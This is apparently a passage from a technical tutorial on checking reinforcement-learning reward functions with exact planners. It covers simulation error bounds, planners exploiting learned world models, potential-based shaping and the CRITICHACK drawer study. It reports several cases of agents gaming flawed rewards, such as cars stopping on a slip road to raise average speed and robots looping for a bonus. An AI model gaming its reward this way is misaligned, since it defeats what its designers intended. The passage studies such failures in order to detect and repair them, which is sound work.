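The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in a policy's value when the model's transition rules are slightly wrong. It measures the error in the rules by the *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of each next state. Suppose an action leads to the kitchen with probability 0.900 and to the hall with probability 0.100, but the model has 0.895 and 0.105. The L1 distance is 0.01, twice the 0.005 of probability that the model moves from the kitchen to the hall, because the sum counts both the kitchen's loss and the hall's gain.

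Suppose the distance is at most 0.01 for every state and action, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99. Every value then lies between 0 and 100. The derivation compares the values of one policy in the two models.

1. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The immediate rewards agree, because the planner uses the training reward code.
2. The averages can differ because the model misplaces 0.005 of the probability. At worst it moves this from a state worth 100 to a state worth 0, which changes the average by 0.5, or 0.495 after discounting.
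3. The averages can also differ because the values of the next states are wrong. If d is the largest error in any state, this adds at most 0.99d.
4. Therefore d ≤ 0.495 + 0.99d, which gives d ≤ 49.5.

Misplacing half a percent of the probability at each step can shift a value by up to half its range. In general, an L1 distance of ε can shift a value by at most γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this limit is too high. The derivation adds another 0.005 of misplaced probability on every step, even for cases in which the two models have already parted. After 200 steps the total equals all the probability there is, and it keeps growing. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two models still agree, which after t steps is at least 0.995ᵗ. This gives

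d ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

or 33.1 in this case. No smaller limit is possible, because one example reaches it exactly. A state really pays 1 on every step forever, but in the model the agent has a 0.005 chance per step of falling into a state that pays nothing. The true value is 100 and the modelled value is 66.9.

In most environments, model errors do less harm than this, because misplaced probability usually lands on a state with nearly the same value, and the agent can often recover. The bound is useless for a physics simulator. If a deterministic model puts a robot's foot a tenth of a millimetre from its true position, it assigns probability 1 to a state that never occurs. The L1 distance is then 2, the largest possible, and the bound allows an error of 99 out of 100.

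The possible error is smaller in short episodes. With the same distance of 0.01, Lobel and Parr's version of the bound for undiscounted episodes allows an error of up to 0.9 out of 20 after 20 steps, but up to 73 out of 200 after 200 steps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the tightness result as a reason to improve how models are trained rather than look for a better bound.

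In the planning test, the designer compares two plans, and the model's estimate may be too high for one and too low for the other. The bound therefore guarantees that a counterexample plan leads in the true environment only if it leads by more than 66 points out of 100 in the model. For the same reason, the best policy in the model can fall short of the true optimum by up to twice the value error. Where possible, running both plans in the true environment is far more informative than the bound.

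### Why planners find the errors

A model can be accurate for most plans and still mislead a planner, because the planner picks the plan with the highest modelled return. That plan may rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its return. Suppose every plan really returns 50, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will average about 58 among ten plans and about 66 among 1,000.

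*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true environment. If policies may depend on the time step, the paper proves that every wrong model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or either the model or the true environment gives every policy the same value. As with Skalse and colleagues' result for rewards, an exploitable model may still rank the best policy first.

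The paper also proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would reverse it in the true environment. The designer therefore can't tell from the ranking alone whether the model or the reward is wrong.

### Learned models

If no simulator exists, engineers can train a neural network on recorded experience to predict what each action will do. Such a *world model* can produce states that never occur in the real environment, and the designer never decided what reward those states should get.

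*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows how a correct reward function can fail in an inaccurate model, using a simple video game called Shooter. Each shot loses 1 point, hitting the centre of a target earns 20, and hitting it elsewhere earns 10. The model predicts each pixel from a small block of pixels around it. In one version the block is too small to include the approaching bullet, so the model produces misshapen explosions that never occur in the game. The reward function gives points for a hit only when a properly shaped explosion appears, which is correct in every state the game can reach. In the model, the misshapen explosions don't register as hits, so shooting loses points and appears to earn none. The planner does badly, and a designer who saw only its plan might wrongly conclude that the penalty for shooting was too high.

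Talvitie's remedy is to run the model and the game side by side and train a new reward function that gives each modelled state the reward from the real game. Planning with this function worked about as well as planning with a perfect model, but a designer who uses it is no longer testing the original reward code.

Recent world models have the same weakness on a larger scale. Many predict a compressed description of a camera image, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to a picture of the goal. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested several models released by other groups. One planner was the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 best, samples new ones around those, and repeats. On a task called Wall, where the agent must go through a door into another room, 56% of plans reached the goal after 11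 rounds of search. Only 39% did after 30 rounds, and 28% after 60, although the predicted results kept getting closer to the goal.

The advice to keep searching until the plan stops changing is harder to apply to a learned model. A plan with a higher return in the true model really does score better under the reward specification, but further search in a learned model may only find larger prediction errors.

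*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) had found almost no such problem with the cross-entropy method. When plans were replayed in the true simulator, only gradient descent had driven the predicted cost far below the real one. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results from Tian and colleagues, because Agrawal and colleagues measured it on a maze task, where Tian and colleagues also found no lost solutions with the same world model and the cross-entropy method. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The cross-entropy method's robustness on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will be robust on another.

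Gradient-based planning is not always worse, either. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners and found that all overestimated their returns by similar amounts, about 2.1 to 2.6. It found no evidence that combining a gradient-based planner with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone.

In Tian and colleagues' tests, the model's predicted cost separated failed plans from successful ones little better than guessing. They improved the plans by training a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states and penalising plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%.

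Watching the plan inside the model can mislead a person too. *WoVR* (2026) shows a world model predicting a successful grasp where the real robot fails. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted videos with a true simulator on three tasks for two-armed robots. Earlier world models often showed failed grasps as successes, and the success rates they predicted were off by 12.9 percentage points on average. A new model reduced the error to 7.1 points. The designer should therefore judge the plan in the true simulator or on the real robot.

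Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested a learned reward by planning in the true simulator, so that errors in a dynamics model could not explain any failures. They also ran the same planner with the true reward, and the comparison showed that the learned reward was at fault. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, planning with the true reward raised the return from 898 to 1,090. With a reward learned from 300 human comparisons, every search except the gentlest left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, although the planner's starting policy had opened it in all ten of its runs.

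On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, searching harder lowered the return from 575 to 396 even with the true reward, so the planner itself was part of the problem. The robot usually fell before the end of the episode, and the planner planned only 20 steps ahead.

### Information the agent lacks

An agent usually sees only part of the state that a planner can use. Suppose the simulator flips a coin ten times and covers it after each flip. Each time, the agent can bet on heads or tails, for +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, or decline and get +0.1. A bet is worth 0 on average, so the agent does best by always declining, for a return of 1. The designer wants it to decline, so the specification is correct.

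If restoring a saved state also resets the random number generator, as it can in tree search, the planner finds a sequence of bets that wins all ten times, for a return of 10. The reward appears to encourage gambling, but no agent could know which bets would win. The same error occurs if the planner can read the covered coin from the simulator's memory.

Fresh random seeds remove this advantage only if the planner scores every candidate plan on many of them, using the same actions on each seed. Finding the best bets for each seed separately and averaging the returns would still give 10. With only five seeds, the planner can bet each time on the side that came up more often, which appears to earn 0.375 per bet on average. With 1,000 seeds, the apparent gain falls to about 0.025, well below the 0.1 for declining. Replaying the bets on new seeds shows their true average of 0.

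If the agent can learn something as it acts, the planner has to search over policies that choose actions from the agent's observations, which can take much more computation than searching over fixed sequences of actions. Suppose the agent can pay 0.2 to look under the cover before betting. Looking and then betting earns 0.8 each time, so the optimal policy gambles and the specification is faulty. A planner that tries only fixed sequences misses this, because the bet has to depend on what the agent saw. A planner that already knows how the coin landed bets without paying to look.

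An even more optimistic planner can choose the outcome of each random event. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (2024) warns that this leads to bad policies when the useful outcomes are unlikely, and suggests adding a penalty for choosing them. A designer who uses such a penalty to guide the search should calculate the final return without it, on randomly sampled outcomes.

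Suppose an exact planner that sees the full state finds only intended behaviour optimal. If the agent can carry out one of those optimal policies from its own observations, the specification also passes for the agent. Extra information never lowers the best achievable return, so the agent can't do better than the planner, and any policy that is optimal for the agent is also optimal for the planner. If the planner instead finds unintended behaviour optimal, a second run limited to the agent's observations is needed to check whether that behaviour is also optimal for the agent.

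### Environments left out of the test

We can learn little about one environment even from an exact model of another. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the reward works well there. The robot then encounters a map that is 5% lava. The designer never thought of lava, so the reward has no penalty for it, and a planner that follows the reward literally sends the robot straight through it.

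In a more realistic version, the robot can't identify the terrain directly and gets 50 noisy measurements from each cell. The designer wants rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fits a formula to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. The formula also assigns lava an arbitrary reward, since no example contained lava. That reward may even be high enough to make the robot head for lava.

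Planning on the training map can't reveal this fault, because every possible reward for lava gives the same plan there. The test had the same limitation in Hungry-Thirsty, where some rewards passed only when food and water were on adjacent corners. A simple precaution is to list the inputs to the reward function and check which never vary across the test environments, because the test can't show how those inputs affect the reward.

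Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted on the training map. Their method infers a range of rewards that would explain why the designer wrote that one, then picks a path that does well even under the least favourable of them. In their experiments, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that followed the reward literally. The method makes the robot cautious about anything new, so it would also avoid unfamiliar terrain that was valuable.

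He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, search for revealing environments before the robot is in use. In their simplified driving task, a car has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. The designer sets the weights of six terms in the reward. The program then repeats three steps:

1. It collects candidate rewards that could explain the designer's choices so far.
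2. It plans with these candidates in many road layouts and picks the layout where the designer's next answer should narrow them down most.
3. It shows the designer how the car behaves there under the current reward, and the designer writes a new one.

Fourteen robotics experts tried this method and two simpler ones, one that chose layouts at random and one that picked those with the most nearby cars and cones. He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as no collisions and no driving off the road, in layouts kept for evaluation. Rewards designed with their method led to the fewest violations. Crowded layouts were often less useful because earlier versions of the reward already handled them. In one case, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

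In several of the layouts that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the seven rules. In some of these, it narrowly missed another vehicle. A program that searched only for rule violations would not have found these layouts.

The search by He and Dragan relies on the model and planner being correct, so a planner error could look like a reward fault. It also requires many plans. With 100 candidate rewards and 100 layouts, each round needs 10,000. Finally, the search covers only the kinds of layout that the designer supplies, so it would never propose a layout with lava if the designer hadn't thought of lava.

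A designer without such a program can test random layouts, but finding rare faults takes many of them. If a reward fails in 1% of layouts, there is a 37% chance that 100 random layouts will all miss the fault, and a 5% chance that 300 will.

### Telling a simulator bug from a reward fault

Suppose a designer rewards a robot arm for how far it moves a box, and expects it to push. The planner instead presses the gripper into the box until the two overlap. The simulator then forces them apart so hard that the box flies three metres, while a good push moves it one metre. The bad plan has the higher return, and four checks can help determine whether the reward or the physics is the cause.

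1. Replay the plan elsewhere. Use a second simulator with a different physics program, or the real system if this is safe. Small differences add up over a long sequence of actions, so a plan can fail in the second simulator for trivial reasons. If possible, also run a controller that follows the same strategy but corrects itself as it goes.

2. Perturb the physics. Change the friction, masses and motor delays by a few percent, and shorten the simulator's time step. If the box barely moves once the time step is halved, the long flight probably came from the way the program handles overlapping objects.

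3. Score the intended behaviour under the same changes. A lower return for the bad plan means little if the push also earns less. What matters is which of the two scores higher in each version.

4. Plan again in the changed simulator. The original trick may stop working while another unintended plan still beats the push. For example, the arm might learn to throw the box.

| Result in the second or changed simulator | Most likely cause |
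|---|---|
| The bad plan still works and outscores the intended behaviour | The reward |
| The bad plan scores lower, and new plans are intended | The original simulator |
| The bad plan scores lower, but a different unintended plan outscores the intended behaviour | The reward, and probably the original simulator too |
| The order changes back and forth under small changes | A near-tie, or a plan that depends on fine physical details |

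The second row applies only if the new search was thorough, because an inexact planner may have missed another bad plan. Two simulators can also share an error, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a run on the real system.

A simulator bug still matters if the agent will train in that simulator. Throwing the box by overlapping it earns the most reward there, so a strong enough learner may find it. The planning test has therefore shown a behaviour the agent could learn, though the designer needs to fix the physics rather than the reward.

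## Acting on the result

Once the designer has ruled out the planner and the simulator as causes of a bad plan, the reward specification needs repair. If the plan is good but the trained agent still misbehaves, the reward may be hard to learn from, which requires different changes.

### Finding the term to change

Most hand-written rewards are a sum of several terms. To find the term responsible for a bad optimum, the designer can replay the bad plan and the intended behaviour and add up each term separately, using the training discount. In the checkpoint loop, where the robot keeps returning for a +1 bonus instead of entering the goal for +10, the returns from A at γ = 0.99 split by term as follows:

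| Term | Loop forever | Straight to the goal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint bonus | 50.25 | 1.00 | +49.25 |
| Goal reward | 0 | 9.90 | −9.90 |
| Total | 50.25 | 10.90 | +39.35 |

The loop scores higher only because of the bonus, so that is the term to change. This method doesn't work if the terms are multiplied, as in the Walk reward of HumanoidBench. In that case, the designer can set one factor at a time to 1 in both trajectories and check which change reverses their ranking.

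The simplest change is a smaller bonus. At γ = 0.99, the robot should go straight to the goal if the bonus is below 0.20. But at γ = 0.999 the limit falls to 0.02. With a 20-step limit and no discounting, any positive bonus makes it optimal to fit in as many laps as possible before entering the goal. Changing when the robot can collect the bonus is more reliable.

### Paying the bonus once

The designer can give the bonus only on the robot's first arrival at B. The reward then depends on the past, so the state needs a flag that records whether the robot has already received the bonus. Without the flag, the planner can't distinguish a first arrival from a later one. The agent should observe the flag too, since otherwise the same move sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes 0, and nothing the agent observes explains the difference.

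Solving again gives 10 for entering the goal from B and 9.80 for turning back. Going straight is now optimal for any γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the two actions tie, and a small penalty per step breaks the tie.

The repair can introduce a new fault if some episodes start at B. A robot that starts there hasn't received the bonus yet, so it can go to A, come back to B for the +1 and then enter the goal. This gives a return of 10.79, compared with 10 for going straight to the goal. The designer can prevent this by setting the flag at the start of those episodes.

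Memory also makes the environment larger. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a grid where the agent has to visit four numbered markers in order, and the state records how many it has visited. This multiplies the number of states by up to five. If the agent could visit the markers in any order, the state would need a separate flag for each, and the number of states could grow sixteenfold.

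### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, can replace the bonus without adding any memory. Suppose the potential Φ is 1 at B and 0 everywhere else. At γ = 0.99, moving from A to B pays 0.99, turning back costs 1, and entering the goal pays 10 − 1 = 9. A lap that starts and ends at B adds

−1 + 0.99 × 0.99 = −0.02

to the return, so the robot no longer profits from it. The next table compares both repairs with the original reward.

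| Plan from A | Original bonus | Once-only bonus | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 10.90 | 10.90 | 9.90 |
| One extra lap, then the goal | 11.68 | 10.70 | 9.70 |
| Loop forever | 50.25 | 1.00 | 0 |

Designers often reward progress towards a goal but forget to penalise movement away from it. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

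Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. The earlier telescoping sum shows this for single trajectories. A proof in Klassen's slides also covers random transitions. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, without shaping. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

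where E is the average over next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, and its solution is Q* − Φ. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. It also lowers the value of any fixed policy by Φ(s), so a policy within 0.1 of the optimum stays within 0.1 of it.

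A lap can earn a positive shaping reward without contradicting the theorem. If the potential at B is −1 instead of 1, a lap from B adds 0.02. The robot still can't gain by looping, because every plan from B collects a total of 1 from shaping, whether it enters the goal at once or never. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that individual moves around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping. The designer should therefore compare total returns rather than the rewards from single laps.

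The same paper states the converse of the theorem. If a shaping term depends only on the current move and has to preserve the optimum under any transition rules and any original reward, it must have this form, apart from rescaling the reward. A designer who can solve the environment exactly can also try other bonuses, and solve it again to check whether the optimum has changed.

A time limit can still break the guarantee by leaving the agent with the potential of its last state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends giving every final state a potential of 0 to prevent this. Suppose B has a potential of 20 and the episode stops after three steps. A robot that ends at B gets a return of 0.99³ × 20 = 19.41, while one that goes to the goal gets 9.90. Setting the potential to 0 when time runs out reduces the return for ending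 at B to 0.

This correction has a drawback for learning. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only reaching the goal is rewarded, the correction gives every failed episode the same return, however close the agent came to the goal, though the shaping still guides individual moves.

The choice between the two repairs depends on whether the checkpoint is part of the task. Suppose we add a shortcut from A directly to the goal. It returns 10, while the route through B returns 9.90 from the goal reward alone. Shaping keeps the shortcut optimal, but the once-only bonus raises the return of the route through B to 10.90 and makes that route optimal. The once-only bonus is therefore the better repair if the robot has to inspect something at B, and shaping is better if the designer added the bonus only to help the robot find the goal.

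### A good optimum that the agent misses

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how often agents miss a known optimum in BRIDGE, their collection of 155 deterministic benchmark environments with exact tables. BRIDGE contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of video games and 33 small grids. The paper gives the size of the largest environment as over 100 million states in one place and tens of millions in another.

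They trained PPO and another neural network algorithm, DQN, for five million steps on each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and failed to in the other 60. DQN found one in 117, and both algorithms failed in 36. Some of the agents that failed may have come close, since only a policy with exactly the optimal return counted. Even so, a designer shouldn't assume that an agent trained on a correct reward will learn the optimal behaviour.

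To explain which environments are hard, the researchers used a simple planner called GORP. At each step, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each sequence with m runs of random play, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. With A actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm simulated steps. The *effective horizon* is

H = k + log_A m

for the cheapest choice of k and m that finds the optimal policy at least half the time. With four actions, k = 2 and m = 64, the effective horizon is 2 + 3 = 5. The random runs then cost as much as looking three steps further ahead by trying every sequence.

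The effective horizon is about as long as the episode if a single sequence of actions earns the only reward, but short if every correct action earns a reward of 1. It stays short even if all these rewards arrive at the end, because random play after a correct action still earns more on average than random play after a wrong one. Delay alone therefore doesn't make a reward hard to learn from. Learning is hardest when random play earns almost the same on average after a correct action as after a wrong one.

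The training results fit this explanation. PPO found the optimum in 80 of the 104 environments where the action that does best under random play is optimal, but in only 15 of the other 51. The step counts predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

A designer who has solved a small environment exactly can apply this result by also calculating the value of each action under random play. If the actions with the highest values are not optimal, the agent may struggle, and shaping might help. This prediction is rough. Across 77 shaped versions of the small grids, the change in learning time predicted from the effective horizon had a correlation with the actual change of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The theory also covers only deterministic environments and does not account for a neural network's ability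 to apply what it learns in one state to similar states.

### Rewards with the same optimum

Sowerby and colleagues showed how much the choice of reward can matter even when the optimum stays the same. They ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps on each of the roughly 5,000 correct rewards from their lava-pit grid, and the number of steps on which the agent preferred the intended action varied widely.

Two properties help explain the difference. One is the lowest discount factor at which the reward still has the right optimum. If this threshold is low, the agent can choose well without looking far ahead, and rewards with a low threshold reliably led to fast learning. The other is the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. If the gap is small, small errors in the agent's estimates can change its choice.

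In a chain of 60 states with the goal at one end, a reward of +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere gives an action gap of about 0.0024 at γ = 0.95. A reward of −1 per step gives a gap of about 0.0485, twenty times larger. The step penalty also improves exploration if the agent's estimates start at 0, because each action it tries then looks worse than the untried ones, so it tries a new one. With a reward only at the goal, the agent wanders at random until it reaches the goal by chance.

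More frequent rewards don't always help. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state of the chain and gave each the same reward, slightly better than an ordinary step. The agent learned more slowly than with no subgoals, but much faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal. These results come mainly from Q-learning on very small problems, and the rankings by Booth and colleagues suggest they may not carry over to other algorithms.

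A change made to speed up learning can also make unwanted behavior optimal. In Jueng's grid with its default rewards, a penalty of 0.1 per step is harmless, but a penalty above about 4.9 makes it optimal to jump into the nearest pit and end the episode. The designer should solve the environment again after every such change.

Potential-based shaping avoids this risk. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose starting estimates include the potentials. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, which an exact planner has already calculated. For the checkpoint problem with only the goal reward, these values are 9.90 at A and 10 at B. With shaping, both correct moves then give a reward of exactly 0 and turning back gives −0.20,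 so the agent can choose correctly from the immediate reward alone.

In a larger environment, the potential has to be a rough estimate. For a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, Klassen gives the example of dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8, which is about the number of steps the agent still needs, and using the negative of that number as the potential.

### Partly optimised policies

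Many agents do better than random behaviour but fall short of the optimum, and a reward can fail for them in ways that don't appear at the optimum. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents of different strengths on them, and judged each agent by a separate true reward. With five of the nine flawed rewards, agents scored lower on the true reward as they became more capable, and in four of those five cases the drop was sudden.

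In one case, self-driving cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favours short journey times, but the agents' reward measures average speed. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop on the slip road. This keeps the average speed high because most of the cars are on the motorway and can keep moving fast, but the passengers in the stopped cars make no progress.

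An agent's behaviour can get worse without its reward rising. When Pan and colleagues gave agents in a traffic task finer control over their acceleration, the flawed reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. The four rewards that caused no drop may still have bad optima, since the researchers trained agents and did not calculate the optimal policies.

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why behaviour can improve and then get worse. Every policy corresponds to a point that records how often it visits each state and action, and all these points form a solid with flat sides. Each reward has a direction in which its return rises steadily. If the directions for the flawed and true rewards are similar, a learner that starts inside the solid and optimises the flawed reward improves both returns at first. Once it reaches a side, it can only move along that side, and doing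 so may raise the flawed return while lowering the true one.

They also prove that a learner can avoid the drop by stopping early if the designer knows an upper limit on the angle between the two directions, though a designer rarely knows the angle for a real task. Stopping early prevented the drop in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

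If the designer has an exact solution, it is easy to inspect partly optimised policies directly. One formula that Karwowski and colleagues use chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(Q*(s, a) / α)

where a smaller α means stronger optimisation. Take the original checkpoint reward at γ = 0.95, where going straight is optimal by only 0.025. With α = 0.1, the robot turns back at B 44% of the time. After the shaping repair the gap is 0.975, and it turns back about once in 17,000 visits. Both rewards have the right optimum, but only the shaped one makes a half-trained robot likely to follow it. Real learners don't follow this formula exactly, so the percentages are only a guide.

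Another approach is to keep the agent close to behaviour that people already trust. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, such as a model of human driving, on which the flawed and true rewards are correlated. When agents optimised only the flawed reward, the correlation broke down and they did worse than the base policy. When the researchers penalised agents for visiting states and actions at different rates from the base policy, the true reward was higher in every environment they tested. Such a penalty is part of the specification, so if training uses one, the planner has to include it. Otherwise the planner will optimise a different reward from the one used in training.

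### Checking a reward on the initial policy

Training on a reward can make a failure more common even when the reward ranks that failure below success. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found this with Robometer, a neural network that scores a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. When they used it to improve a policy for opening the middle of several drawers, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

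The initial policy succeeded in 17% of runs and opened the wrong drawer in 14%. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer runs 0.61, while the average over all runs was 0.32. In most failed runs, the policy made little progress and scored low, so training replaced these runs with both successes and wrong-drawer runs.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training with a penalty for departing from the initial policy. The best policy multiplies each run's probability under the initial policy by exp(r/β), where r is the score and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average. We can see what stronger optimisation does by assuming that every run gets the average score of its type.

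| Optimisation strength (1/β) | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 58% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 100 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

In this simplified version, the best possible behaviour is to succeed every time, so the reward would pass the planning test. Yet at a strength of 10, the robot opens the wrong drawer more than twice as often as before training. Real scores vary within each type, which can make the outcome worse. In two runs with a different training method, the robot concentrated on the behaviour with the highest scores, and successes fell as wrong-drawer failures replaced them.

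The researchers turned this explanation into a check that a designer can run before training:

1. Run the initial policy, between 120 and 512 times in their studies.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they could replace.

The last step requires some knowledge of the policy. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer run could replace any other run. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube but chose between two cubes by their position, so wrong stacks mainly replaced correct ones, and the designer has to compare those two outcomes.

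The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. For one arrangement of the cubes, it predicted more wrong stacks, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. For two other arrangements, it predicted no increase, and the rate fell to zero. However, the nine studies cover only two tasks, and several share the same initial policy.

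Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by removing the credit it gave to wrong-object failures. After each run, they moved every object the instruction didn't mention back to its original place in the simulator, rendered the images again, and scored the new images. Wrong-drawer runs then scored 0.19 on average, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training with this reward raised successes by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the true completion record. In trials on a real robot arm, policies trained with the original Robometer reward opened the wrong drawer 24% of the time, compared with 11% for policies trained with the repaired reward.

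This check needs no planner or exact model, and it takes far less work than the 5,040 runs of one training session. But it can only assess failures that the initial policy produces, so it would miss an exploit that nobody has seen, which a planner might find. Designers should do both if they can, because the check covers the start of training and the planned optimum shows where stronger optimisation could lead.

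### Agents that don't pursue reward

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led an agent to get it, and doesn't thereby make the agent value reward itself. A reward for picking up rubbish, for example, strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Turner also rejects the idea that a reward function represents how good each outcome is. If this is right, we shouldn't expect training to produce an agent that maximises the reward, and finding out what such an agent would do may seem pointless.

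The results from BRIDGE give this objection some support, since PPO missed the optimum in 60 of 155 environments. An agent that has never tried a loop has never been rewarded for looping, so training has not reinforced that behaviour. But PPO reached the exact optimum in the other 95 environments. Whatever those agents value, the optimum described their behaviour in their training environment, though it may not describe how they would behave elsewhere.

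The planning test evaluates the reward specification rather than predicting what the agent will do, so it doesn't depend on the agent wanting reward. If the optimum is to loop forever, every lap earns reward in training, and a robot that happens to find the loop will get more reward than one that enters the goal. Even on Turner's account, this strengthens the computations that produced the loop. The designer therefore has a reason to fix the reward whether or not a particular agent would have found the fault.

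The objection is strongest for algorithms such as PPO, which use the reward only to adjust the policy during training. An agent that searches for high-reward plans while it acts, like the robot controllers in MuJoCo MPC, may carry out a counterexample plan as soon as it finds one.
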